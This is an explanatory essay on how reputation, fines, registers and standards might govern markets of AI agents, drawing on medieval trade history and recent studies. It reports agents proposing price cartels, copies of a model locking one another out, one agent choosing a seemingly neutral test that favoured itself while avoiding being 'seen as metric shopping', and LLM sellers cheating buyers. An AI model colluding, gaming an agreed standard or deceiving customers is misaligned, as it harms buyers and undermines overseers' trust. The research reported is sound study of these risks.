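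The simulations are good evidence that language models can propose a price cartel, negotiate its terms and make excuses for it without being asked. But they are a poor guide to how often agents would do this for a real firm, whose instructions might forbid it and whose managers might read the emails. Researchers could test how much the simulated setting affects the agents' behavior by running the same market several times and changing only whether the agents are led to believe it is real.

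## Enforcement by reputation, fines and exclusion

When Sol undercut the price it had just proposed, its rivals could punish it only by giving up some of their own profit. A fine would have cost them nothing, but nobody could make Sol pay one. Medieval merchants had a similar problem, because a court in one town could seldom enforce a ruling against a trader who had gone home to another. Economic historians have studied how these merchants made each other keep promises, and several groups now propose similar arrangements for AI agents.

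### A boycott without judges

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) studies the Champagne fairs, the centre of European long-distance trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Merchants there often brought samples and promised to deliver more goods of the same quality later. The paper models each trade as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two honest traders earn $100 each, but a trader who cheats an honest partner earns $180 and the partner loses $50. If both cheat, neither earns anything.

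Two merchants who meet often can punish each other directly for cheating. At a large fair, the victim may never meet the cheat again, so somebody else has to punish him. In the simplest scheme, the cheat's next trading partner cheats him, and he has to accept this by trading honestly. After that, everyone treats him as honest again.

Write α for the profit from cheating an honest partner and β for the victim's loss, both as multiples of the honest profit. If δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next, the scheme works when

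δ ≥ (α − 1) / (1 + β) and δ ≥ β / (1 + β)

If the first condition holds, an honest trader has no reason to cheat, because he would gain α − 1 today but lose β in his next trade instead of earning 1. If the second holds, a trader who has cheated accepts his punishment, because cheating again to avoid the loss would get him punished by the merchant after that. In the example, α is 1.8 and β is 0.5, so the thresholds are 0.53 and 0.33, and the scheme works if the discount factor is at least 0.53.

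But the next merchant has to know that he is dealing with a cheat. News of cheating spreads in a small community, but keeping everyone in a large one informed about every trade would be far too expensive. Milgrom and colleagues argue that the judges at the fairs existed to solve this problem.

### Query, trade, complain and pay

The law merchant was the body of commercial rules that medieval traders developed, with judges to apply it. In the model, a trade with a judge goes as follows:

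1. Each merchant pays the judge a small fee to find out whether his partner has an unpaid fine.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A merchant whose partner cheated can pay to bring a complaint, but only if he made a query before the trade.
4. The judge works out what happened and orders the cheat to pay the victim a fine.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. The judge cannot force him.
6. If he refuses, the judge records the debt and reports it to anyone who asks, and nobody who asks will trade honestly with him.

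Suppose a query costs $5, a complaint costs $20 and the discount factor is 0.9. An honest merchant then earns $95 a trade after paying for his query. The system has to overcome four temptations:

| Temptation | Why the merchant resists | Condition in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the query | He could not complain, so his partner would cheat him | The query costs less than $100 |
| Cheat | The fine is at least as large as the gain | Fine of at least $180 − $100 = $80 |
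| Let a cheat go | The fine covers the cost of complaining | Fine of at least $20 |
| Refuse to pay | He would lose all his future trade | Fine of at most 0.9 × $95 / (1 − 0.9) = $855 |

Any fine from $80 to $855 works. A fine of $170 would also compensate the victim fully, because he lost $50 instead of earning $100 and then paid $20 to complain.

If merchants trade so rarely that the discount factor is 0.4, staying in the market is worth 0.4 × $95 / 0.6 = $63. No merchant would then pay the $80 fine needed to deter cheating, so the system fails. It works only if the discount factor is at least 0.46. Asking one cheap question before each trade is therefore nearly as effective as perfect information, since the minimum would still be 0.44 if everyone knew for free who had cheated and shunned them for ever.

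Milgrom and colleagues attribute this to how the system bundles private and public benefits. A merchant makes a query to protect his own right to complain, and learns whom to shun. When he complains to get his money back, he also warns others. The query fees also pay the judge when there are no disputes.

The judge could abuse this position by threatening to report a debt that doesn't exist. A clean record is worth up to $855 to a merchant, who might pay a large bribe to prevent the report. Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can survive some threats of this kind, but they don't try to cover every form of bribery and extortion. Whoever runs a register of AI agents would have the same power over them.

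Competitors could use these rules to enforce a price. Either of the two software-subscription sellers gains $18 in a round by cutting the agreed price from $12 to $9, so a $20 fine, paid to the other seller, would make the cut unprofitable without a price war. But the threat of exclusion behind the fine is weaker for sellers than for merchants, who need one another to trade with, because a seller can serve its customers even if all its rivals shun it. Exclusion can enforce a price agreement only if the group controls something the seller needs, such as a directory that buyers search or the wholesale supplies that Opus 5 offered its rivals.

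### Private judges or public courts?

Historians dispute whether the fairs worked like this. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, argue that public institutions enforced the contracts. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts, and by the 1170s they had appointed wardens to police the fairs. By the 1220s the wardens held a court throughout each fair, where merchants could register contracts and unpaid creditors could complain. By the 1260s they could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Town and church courts competed with them for cases, which gave every court a reason to judge foreigners fairly.

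This is strong evidence against the idea that the merchants managed without a state. It is weaker evidence against the model itself, which allows the judge to be a local official appointed by the local lord. The counts also used exclusion where their officers had no power. In 1242–3, people from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants on their way to the fairs, and the count threatened to ban every Piacenzan merchant unless the victims were compensated. The fairs are therefore a better precedent for a register of agents backed by a government than for one that agents run themselves.

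### The Maghribi traders

The best-known case for private enforcement concerns the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Muslim Mediterranean whose letters survived in a Cairo synagogue. They sent goods to human agents overseas, who could easily lie about the price they got. *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (Greif, 1989) argues that the Maghribis hired agents from their own group and wrote to each other about how those agents behaved. If an agent cheated one merchant, all of them refused to hire him until he paid compensation.

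Suppose an agent earns 10 dinars for an honest voyage, could steal 50 instead, and would earn 4 in other work. With a discount factor of 0.9, an honest career is worth 10 / 0.1 = 100 dinars. If he steals and no Maghribi hires him again, he gets 50 + 0.9 × 4 / 0.1 = 86, so he stays honest. If only his victim shunned him and another merchant hired him straight away, he would get 50 + 0.9 × 10 / 0.1 = 140, so he would steal.

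The other merchants have a selfish reason to join the boycott. An agent whom nobody else will hire has no future work to lose by cheating, so a merchant who took him on for a single voyage would have to pay him 50 dinars to keep him honest, when other agents cost 10.

Edwards and Ogilvie disputed this history too, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012). They found that the Maghribis used courts and did business with outsiders, and they saw little evidence in the letters of a whole community boycotting a cheat. Greif replied in *The Maghribi Traders: A Reappraisal?* (2012) that Edwards and Ogilvie had misread some documents and relied on unrepresentative ones. He also argued that the law played only a marginal part in relations between merchants and their overseas agents.

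A threat that works rarely has to be carried out, so the small number of recorded boycotts does not settle the argument, and Greif's explanation is hard to confirm. Neither side denies that a trader's reputation mattered, but they disagree about whether a closed group enforced it together. This matters for AI agents because an open market has no such group.

### What guilds enforced

*Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) uses similar reasoning to explain merchant guilds. A ruler who wants foreign trade promises to protect visiting merchants, but may gain by robbing one of them. Suppose 1,000 merchants each pay him $1 in tax every season, and he can rob any one of them of $20. If only the victim stays away afterwards, the ruler loses future taxes worth 0.9 × $1 / 0.1 = $9, so the robbery is profitable. If all 1,000 stay away, he loses $9,000.

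A joint boycott is hard to maintain because goods become scarce in the boycotted town, so any merchant who breaks the boycott can sell there at a very high price. A guild therefore needed power over its members. When the Hansa, a league of German trading towns, imposed an embargo on Bruges in 1358, it threatened to permanently expel any town that disobeyed. Greif and his co-authors suggest that a guild's monopoly at home could help, because it gave members profits they could lose by disobeying.

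Seller agents that depend on one large platform might have a similar case for acting together if the platform withheld money it owed them. But a group that can halt all its members' sales to recover that money can also halt them to raise prices.

Craft guilds, which organised trades such as weaving and baking, claimed to protect customers from bad work. Ogilvie's *The Economics of Guilds* (2014) finds that they were much better at protecting their members from competition. They limited the number of masters, charged high entry fees and kept out women, Jews and migrants. Their quality inspections were often superficial, and merchants or town officials could check goods without a guild. The historian S. R. Epstein defended guilds for making apprenticeships work and so passing on skills. Even if he is right, the need for training does not explain why guilds excluded competent women.

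This pattern is unsurprising because a guild's members profit when it keeps a rival out, whereas punishing bad work mostly benefits customers and makes an enemy of a member. An authority judging a group of seller agents could therefore look at its penalties as well as its rules. If the group says it protects quality but mostly excludes sellers for low prices, its penalties are better evidence of its purpose than its stated aim.

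### Ostrom's design principles

Ostrom drew her design principles from groups that had managed a fishery, forest, pasture or irrigation system for a long time. She found that these groups tended to have:

- clear limits on who may use the resource and on where it ends
- rules that suit local conditions and share costs roughly in proportion to benefits
- a way for most of the people affected to take part in changing the rules
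- monitors who are users themselves or answer to the users
- sanctions that start small and grow with repeated or serious violations
- cheap and quick ways to settle disputes
- a government that accepts the users' right to organise
- in large systems, small organisations nested inside larger ones.

Monitoring matters because people will usually make sacrifices to keep a rule only if they believe that others are keeping it too. An irrigator who can see that his neighbours take no more than their share doesn't feel like a fool for taking only his own.

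Small first sanctions limit the harm a group does when it punishes an honest agent by mistake. Suppose a market expels any agent after one recorded violation, and 1 per cent of honest trades lead to a false report. After 69 trades each, about half of the honest agents will have been expelled. If the first penalty were a small fine instead, an honest agent could keep trading after a false report, and a real cheat would still learn that it was being watched.

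The law merchant model seems to support the opposite approach, because a fine below $80 does not deter a merchant who can gain $80 by cheating. Both approaches can be right if the same people stay for a long time. A first fine of $10 can deter a merchant who expects the second to be $200, but not one who plans to cheat only once.

Sanctions can also use up the gains they are meant to protect. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner let people who shared a resource pay to fine each other. Participants who could not talk fined each other so heavily that the cost cancelled out much of the benefit. Groups that could talk and chose their own system of fines earned around 90 per cent of the maximum.

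A cartel could satisfy nearly all of these principles and would probably last longer if it did. The exception is the principle that most people affected by the rules can help change them, because a price agreement affects customers more than anyone and no cartel gives customers a say in it.

### Agents that can change their names

All these systems depend on a cheat remaining recognisable. The merchant in the example would pay a fine of up to $855 because refusing would end his trade. If an AI agent can open a new account for $5 and trade on normal terms at once, it will never pay a fine above $5, which is too little to deter it from cheating for a gain of $80. Graduated sanctions also fail, because each offence under a new name counts as a first offence.

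A market can discourage agents from starting again under new names by making newcomers wait to earn a profit. If an agent must complete its first trade without profit, starting again costs it 0.9 × $95 = $85.50 in present value, just enough to deter cheating. But honest newcomers have to wait too, and if established sellers set the wait, they have an incentive to make it longer than is needed to deter cheating.

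In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) modelled an agent that can abandon its identity and found that a better reputation can make cheating more tempting. An agent with a good record has more future business to lose by cheating, but clients also trust it with more money, which it could steal.

In the simplest version of Gatta and colleagues' model, reputations change so slowly that an agent can treat its volume of business as fixed. Suppose a top agent handles $1,000 of business per period and a new one handles $10. With the model's baseline values, an honest agent keeps 6 per cent of its business as a fee, a cheat takes 70 per cent once, and starting again costs $50. The discount factor is 0.9.

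| Business per period | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating and starting again |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | $24 / 0.1 = $240 | $280 − $50 + $5 = $235 |
| $1,000 | $60 / 0.1 = $600 | $700 − $50 + $5 = $655 |

The last $5 is the value of the small business the agent can run under its new name. An agent with $400 of business stays honest, but cheating pays once its business passes about $446. A client who picks the agent with the best record would pick the one with the most to gain from theft. With a discount factor of 0.95, the top agent's honest business is worth $1,200 and cheating no longer pays, so this result depends heavily on how much the agent values future income.

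It can help to require a stake, which is a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats. Suppose the agent has to deposit 30 per cent of the business it handles, and tying up that money costs it 3 per cent of the deposit each period. At $1,000 of business, staying honest is then worth $51 / 0.1 = $510, while cheating is worth about $355. A stake also solves the law merchant's problem of cheats who refuse to pay, because the market already holds the money.

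In the model, a larger stake never raises the quality that an honest agent chooses and can lower it, because the agent earns less on each extra client and so has less reason to do good work. Stakes also favour sellers with plenty of cash, although this effect cannot appear in the model, which has only one agent. Gatta and colleagues have not yet tested the model on data from real agent markets, and they leave out owners who run many accounts and have them praise each other.

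The model also has the counterintuitive result that cheating generally pays in fewer situations if the agent has to start again from nothing than if it keeps its account with a lower rating. A long track record still attracts business after one bad review. Closing the account is therefore a harsher penalty than making the agent keep its old name, as long as a new track record is slow to build.

### Registers, deposits and copies

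Engineers have proposed some of the parts such a system would need. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, describes three public registers. One gives each agent an identifier, another collects feedback from its clients, and the third holds other evidence about it, such as cryptographic proofs. ERC-8183, proposed in February 2026, adds a way to hold a client's payment until an evaluator accepts or rejects the work.

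These standards do much of what the judge's record did, but they leave a large gap. Gatta and colleagues point out that ERC-8004 identifies an account without establishing who is economically responsible for it. Anyone can open another account. The evaluator in ERC-8183 also acts as a judge, and somebody has to make sure it is honest.

More ambitious designs add separate bodies to write rules and settle disputes. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes such a design for NetX, a blockchain project, with deposits and fines in the project's own token. Ruan illustrates it with a hypothetical case of cross-border payments, which is not evidence that it would keep agents honest.

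Copying an agent that has an unpaid fine raises the question of whether the copy owes the money. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) simulated a market in which 16 route-planning agents each had one exact copy, and ran the same 64 tasks under three sets of rules. Depending on the rules, the copy was a new and independent supplier, a licensed skill whose original owner received the payment, or a successor that took over the original's standing commitments but not its bank balance.

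The agents did the same work in all three runs, with the same routes and completion times, and only the legal facts differed. The market had 40 participants when copies counted as suppliers or successors, and 24 when they counted as licensed skills. The agents' technical behaviour did not show who was responsible for a copy, so a market's rules have to specify this. But every task in the simulation succeeded, so no copy was held responsible for a failure, and Gurney and Morstatter make no claim about incentives.

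If each copy of an agent counts as a new supplier, an owner can escape any fine the law merchant imposes by copying the agent and deleting the original. Keeping the owner responsible for all the copies prevents this.

Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to make somebody responsible for an agent's actions. A market could require every agent to be registered to a person or company that answers for them. This is simple, but courts rarely hold people liable for acts they could not foresee, and owners may be unable to foresee what an agent with very general instructions will do. Alternatively, the law could treat the agent as a legal person that owns assets, which a court could seize. These assets work like a stake, and fail in the same way if the agent owns too little.

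According to Greif, if a medieval merchant did not pay a foreign creditor and his home court did nothing, the creditor's town seized the goods of any merchant from the same place. Edwards and Ogilvie deny that the Champagne fairs enforced contracts this way. A market could similarly suspend all of an owner's agents when one of them refuses to pay. Suspending every agent built on the same developer's model would make much less sense, since thousands of unrelated firms may use that model.

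Permanent records are not always best either. Hadfield and Koh cite theoretical work in which erasing some records stops buyers from concentrating on a few agents with long, favourable histories. They also cite Pei (2025), who studied traders that can manipulate their own records. Cooperation always broke down if the traders were long-lived, but could sometimes survive if their lifespans were moderate.

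Weak identities help customers in one way, by making cartels harder to run. A subscription seller that has agreed to charge $12 could open a second shop under another name and charge $9 there. Its partner would see a new competitor and have nobody to punish. A public register linking every agent to its owner would reveal who owns the second shop, so it would help cartels as well as honest buyers. The medieval judge's way of sharing information avoids some of this danger. He told a merchant whether a particular partner had an unpaid fine, which is all a buyer needs to know. A register of agents could provide the same information without showing rivals who owns each shop.

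### Do language models punish cheats?

A register works only if somebody is willing to complain, and shunning a cheat can mean giving up a profitable trade. Researchers have used public goods games to test whether language models will make such sacrifices. Each player decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. If four players share a pot that grows by 60 per cent, each dollar put in returns $1.60 to the group but only 40 cents to the player who contributed it. A free rider puts in nothing and still takes a share.

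In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), language models chose between a group with sanctions, where agents could spend their own money to reward or punish others, and a group without them. The study was adapted from an experiment with people, in which only about a third chose the group with sanctions at first, but by the end nearly everyone had joined it and most contributed generously.

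Language models behaved less consistently. Some reached and sustained a high level of cooperation. Others alternated between more and less cooperation, gradually stopped cooperating, or followed a fixed strategy whatever happened. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, had particular trouble cooperating, while some models that don't reason this way cooperated well.

Li and Shirado (2025) found a similar gap in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. In a single-round public goods game, GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of trials and o1 in 20 per cent. Across several games, reasoning models were also less willing to pay to punish unfair players. o1 may have worked out the textbook answer for a single round, where a selfish player has no reason to contribute or punish, but groups with more reasoning agents also earned less in repeated games.

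The ability to punish helps some models but not others. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had agents give money to strangers after seeing how those strangers had treated others. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned more when they could also pay to punish, but groups of GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash agents did not.

These models are all several generations old, and the results may not hold for current ones. The results do fit Tran and Yu's finding that no language model learned on its own to start a price war against a cheat. An agent that won't accept a loss to punish others is bad at protecting a shared resource, but the same reluctance in a cartel member should be good for customers.

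More recent models may be better at ending a conflict. In the August 2026 study that also included the pricing game, Anthropic gave three copies of a model incompatible instructions for the same piece of software, in 120 four-hour runs per model. The copies did not know about each other at the start. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce that all three copies accepted. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. More capable models did not always use less force, since copies of the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace.

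The agents had no judge, although Anthropic notes that they asked for a human to intervene in many of the successful runs. They were also copies of the same model, which may have made a truce easier than it would be between competing firms' agents. Anthropic warns that agents in general enter a market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents created their own way to settle a dispute. Each had orders to rewrite the software in a different programming language, so they agreed to test which version performed best and let the winner keep the project. The losers accepted the result and gave up their original instructions. But the winning agent had picked the standard they agreed to, after looking for tests that would appear neutral but favour its own language. It had also reminded itself not to be "seen as metric shopping".

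## How agents come to share a standard, and whom it excludes

The Mythos 5 agents settled their dispute with a shared test, and the agent that picked the test won. Most shared rules start with the ordinary needs of trade. Before two agents can trade, they need a common order format, and the buyer needs to know what the seller means by "inspected". Agents usually follow a shared format without enforcement, but each member has an incentive to break a quality rule.

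### Why everyone may keep the worse format

Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent can each use an old order format or a new one. The table gives what each earns per day, with the buyer's earnings first.

| | Seller uses new | Seller uses old |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer uses new | $10, $10 | $0, $5 |
| Buyer uses old | $5, $0 | $6, $6 |

Either agent would lose $5 by going back to the old format alone when both use the new one, and $6 by switching to the new format alone when both use the old one. Each therefore keeps to whichever format they share because the other does, without monitoring or fines. A price agreement is not self-enforcing in this way, since each subscription seller could earn more by leaving the $12 agreement. The philosopher David Lewis built his 1969 account of social conventions on coordination problems like this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry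 on convention notes that most accounts treat conventions as "up to us", meaning that people could have settled on something else.

Both agents would prefer the new format, but each earns more by using it only if the other is at least 55 per cent likely to use it too. An agent with no idea what the other will do should therefore stay with the old one. Game theorists call the new format payoff-dominant and the old one risk-dominant. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) cites work by Kandori and colleagues in which persistent small shocks lead to the risk-dominant outcome in the long run. In a group of 100 agents with these payoffs, 55 would have to switch by mistake to move the group from the old format to the new, but only 46 to move it back.

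Economists disagree about how often whole industries get stuck like this. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that firms can stay trapped in an inferior standard when they have incomplete information, but not when they have complete information and identical preferences. Spulber, in *Unlocking Technology*, argues that consumers can eliminate lock-in by coordinating.

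AI agents seem to strengthen Spulber's case because they can easily ask thousands of trading partners about their plans. A promise to use the new format is also believable. An agent that secretly planned to keep the old format would earn $6 if its partner kept it too, but only $5 if the partner switched, so it would have no reason to falsely promise to switch. Sol's promise to charge $2.15 was less believable because Sol earned more when its rivals believed it.

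Agents may not need to agree on a standard. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists four ways to make products work together: users choose for themselves, a standards body negotiates, everyone follows a leader, or users rely on converters or support several formats at once. Converters may suit language models especially well, since a model can often translate an order from one format into another. Where translation is easy and reliable, a poor format does little damage, and a firm that owns a popular format has less power over others.

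### Groups of language models that agree on a letter

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether language models settle on a convention when nobody tells them which one to use. They put 24 agents running on the same model in a group and repeatedly paired two at random. Each agent picked a letter from a list of ten, shuffled each time. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. An agent could see only its own last five interactions. The prompt never mentioned a group, so no agent had a reason to aim for group-wide agreement.

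The groups agreed on a single letter anyway. Those running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or either of two versions of Meta's Llama 3 did so within 15 rounds, and those on the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed.

In a simpler version with only the letters Q and M, agents showed no clear preference when first asked, yet all 40 Llama 3 groups and all 40 Llama 3.1 groups settled on M. The preference came from how agents reacted to their history, so asking single agents for their first choice would not reveal it. A Llama 3.1 agent that had picked M when its partner picked Q, and then Q when its next partner picked M, returned to M 85 per cent of the time. When the letters were swapped, an agent returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time.

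Flint Ashery and colleagues then planted agents that always picked the other letter, and counted how many it took to overturn an established convention.

| Model | Group size | Planted agents needed to overturn M | Planted agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

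Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any planted agents. In the experiments with people that the paper cites, about a quarter of the group was enough to overturn a convention. The range for language models is too wide for any single figure to be useful for a market. It also matters who can add agents. If a new account costs $5, a firm could plant enough agents to move a small market towards a format that suits its own software. A real format would probably be harder to overturn than a letter, though, because switching costs money and one format may be better than another.

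Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may have recognised the game from their training data. When they showed the rules to 14 models, most identified a coordination game and described repeating a successful choice as the best strategy. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that every model they asked described the game as having only one partner. If each pair had kept the first letter that worked, the group would have split between several letters. Recognising the game also does not explain why M wins or why a minority can overturn it. The reply is convincing on these points, but it leaves open how much the training data helped the models agree at all. For someone running a marketplace, that question matters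 less than which convention the agents will choose.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) repeated the ten-name game with 12 open models, most of them small. Ten of the 12 formed a convention in at least 90 per cent of runs. For seven models, the smallest tested share of planted agents that overturned the convention was between 20 and 40 per cent, so the true tipping points may be somewhat lower. For two others, even 40 per cent was too few.

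Agreement sometimes depended on trivial details. Agents running on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, stopped forming conventions when the prompt described their persona in a table instead of a sentence. In another test, each agent saw the names in its own random order. Seven of eight models still agreed every time, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents had mostly agreed because they already favoured the same names, and that they negotiated only when shuffling disrupted that shared preference.

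The outcome becomes more predictable in larger groups. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups far too large to run directly. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Given "her" and "his", groups based on Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi chose "her", while those based on GPT-4o and Llama chose "his".

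Large groups can also fail to agree on a standard. Some large Llama groups in the same study never agreed. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites work by De Marzo and colleagues in which agents agreed only below a certain group size.

If thousands of agents in a marketplace run on one model, they may therefore adopt the same convention every time, whether or not it is a good one, and a model update could change it. Most real markets would include different models, but neither of the studies by Flint Ashery's group mixed them.

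### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

Agents without a protocol can waste most of a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote background programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. Anthropic does not say how many jobs an orderly queue would have run, so these figures do not give the exact loss.

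A common request format would not have solved this problem, because each agent gains by asking more often than the others. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on good practice, but notes that its success would depend on their prompts, their motivations and the model. If they agreed to ask once a minute, each would still gain by asking twice. A better system would give every agent a numbered ticket and notify it when its turn comes. Asking again would then gain nothing, so agents would follow the protocol as readily as a shared format.

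Some agents failed to coordinate even with a forum in another of Anthropic's experiments, in which up to 80 agents built a computer game together. In the largest runs, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 code changes and those running on Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few made it into the shared program. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files.

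Agents running on the same model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of that experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branches of the code the same name. This helps when everyone needs the same format, but it causes trouble when each agent needs its own name or time slot.

### Labels and the temptation to cheat

A seller can claim to meet a quality standard without doing so. In the simulated market of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), an honest seller earns $4 on a high-quality product and $1 on a low-quality one. A seller that sells a low-quality product as high-quality earns $6, and the buyer loses $4.

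In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how such cheating can drive out honest sellers. Imagine ten seller agents that can each supply 20 units a day, and 100 buyers who each want one. Six sellers are careful, and each unit of their product costs $15 to supply and is worth $20 to a buyer. The other four sell a product that costs $4 and is worth $5. Buyers who cannot tell the products apart will pay at most the average value, 0.6 × $20 + 0.4 × $5 = $14. The careful sellers would lose at least $1 on every unit, so they leave. Buyers then expect only the bad product and pay at most $5.

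A label can bring the careful sellers back. Suppose the six form a group that inspects its members' products, at a cost of $1 a unit, and admits only sellers who pass. They can supply 120 units but there are only 100 buyers, so competition pushes the price down to about $16. Each buyer gets a product worth $20 and gains about $4.

The label gives each member a new reason to cheat, because buyers judge the group instead of the individual seller. If one member gets around the inspection and ships the bad product, the average product under the label is still worth $17.50, so buyers keep paying $16 and the cheat saves $11 a unit. If a second member does the same, the average value falls to $15, and the four honest members can no longer cover their costs.

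In Jean Tirole's model in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), a group's bad reputation can outlast the members who earned it. Newcomers inherit it, so they have less to gain from honest work and may cheat as well. Agents built on the same developer's model could share a reputation in this way without having joined any group.

### Who sets the minimum

In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), Hayne Leland showed that a minimum quality standard can help a market where buyers cannot judge quality. He also found that a profession that sets its own standard may set it too high or too low, and that there is some reason to expect it to be too high.

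Suppose the six careful sellers consider a stricter limit on failures that only four of them can meet, although buyers would hardly notice the improvement. Those four can supply only 80 units to 100 buyers, so the price can rise to almost $20. Each of the four would then earn up to $80 a day, where competition had left it almost nothing, so four of the six members would vote for the stricter limit. The buyers' combined gain would fall from about $400 a day to nearly zero, and 20 of them would get no product.

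A minimum quality standard can also make sellers compete harder, as Uri Ronnen showed in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991). Two sellers may offer very different qualities to avoid competing closely, and a minimum forces the lower-quality seller to raise its quality closer to its rival's.

Suppose the keenest of 100 customers would pay up to $100 for the better of two services and $20 for the basic one. The amounts the other customers would pay for each service are spread evenly from there down to zero, and serving one more customer costs nothing. The table compares the equilibrium prices before and after a rule that raises the basic service's value to the keenest customer from $20 to $50.

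| | No minimum | With the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the better service | $42.11 | $28.57 |
| Price of the basic service | $4.21 | $7.14 |
| Customers who buy | 79 | 86 |
| Income of the better seller | $2,216 | $1,633 |
| Income of the basic seller | $111 | $204 |

Customers of the better service pay less. The basic service costs about $3 more but is two and a half times as good. In Ronnen's model the better seller also raises its quality somewhat, which this example leaves out.

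The basic seller still has to pay for the improvement, and if that costs more than $204, it leaves the market. The remaining seller can then charge $50, serve half the customers and take in $2,500. The better seller would therefore oppose a moderate minimum but welcome one that its rival cannot afford to meet. An established firm's support for a strict standard is weak evidence of whether the standard helps customers.

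### Language models as sellers of uncertain quality

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents buy and sell a repair-like service. Each buyer was equally likely to have a small or a large problem, and only the seller knew which. A small treatment cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while a large one cost 6 and fixed both. Without rules, a seller could provide a smaller treatment than the buyer needed, provide a larger one than needed, or charge for the large treatment after giving the small one.

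When buyers and sellers met only once, most of these markets broke down unless sellers were liable, meaning they had to solve the buyer's problem. Liability brought all the buyers into the market. In theory, a weaker rule that let buyers verify which treatment they had received should also have worked. A seller that charges 3 for the small treatment and 7 for the large one earns 1 either way, so it has no reason to recommend the wrong one, and buyers should prefer it. But the GPT-5.1 buyers looked at how low the prices were, not at which treatment earned the seller more.

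Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most buyers entered the market, but sellers kept cheating unless they were instructed to care about others. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds had small and mixed effects. The study covers one model and one kind of service, but it suggests that agents may benefit more from a standard that guarantees a result than from one that discloses information, because disclosure helps only buyers that know how to use the information.

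A penalty can also make AI sellers more honest. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yu (2026) found that language-model merchants made false claims freely when lying carried no penalty, but far less often once it reduced their sales. Asking them to reflect at the same points without the penalty did not explain the change.

The researchers wrote the rules in both studies, and the experimenters designed the sanctions in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. No published experiment appears to have let competing seller agents write and enforce their own quality standard. Anthropic had 45 agents search for software flaws and review each other's findings, but the agents shared one goal and a separate arbiter made the final decisions.

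Lee and colleagues argue that no existing system fully combines individual goals, shared rules, autonomy and large scale, which may partly explain the gap. Researchers could still learn from a small experiment in which sellers vote on a minimum and a newcomer then arrives with a good, cheap product. They could see whether the sellers raise the minimum to keep the newcomer out.

### The Sugar Institute's uniform terms

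A trade group's rules about how its members sell can raise prices even if the rules don't mention price. In the late 1920s, nearly all US cane sugar refiners joined the Sugar Institute. David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied notes from its weekly meetings in *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001). They found that the Institute made members' business practices uniform, so that refiners could see when a rival cut its price. It did not fix prices or output.

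Refiners had given favoured customers secret concessions. Suppose the list price was $5 for 100 pounds of sugar. A refiner that quietly paid 10 cents of the customer's freight and 10 cents of its storage was charging $4.80, but a rival comparing price lists would see no difference. The Institute's code required members to announce their prices and terms openly and offer them to every customer. Because the rules fixed freight and storage, a refiner could cut its price only by announcing the cut, which its rivals could then match.

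The refiners defended the code as a way to end unfair discrimination between customers, and small customers without a secret discount may well have felt cheated. But secret discounts also weaken a cartel, so ending them helped the refiners more than it helped the small customers, who were now treated equally but paid a higher price.

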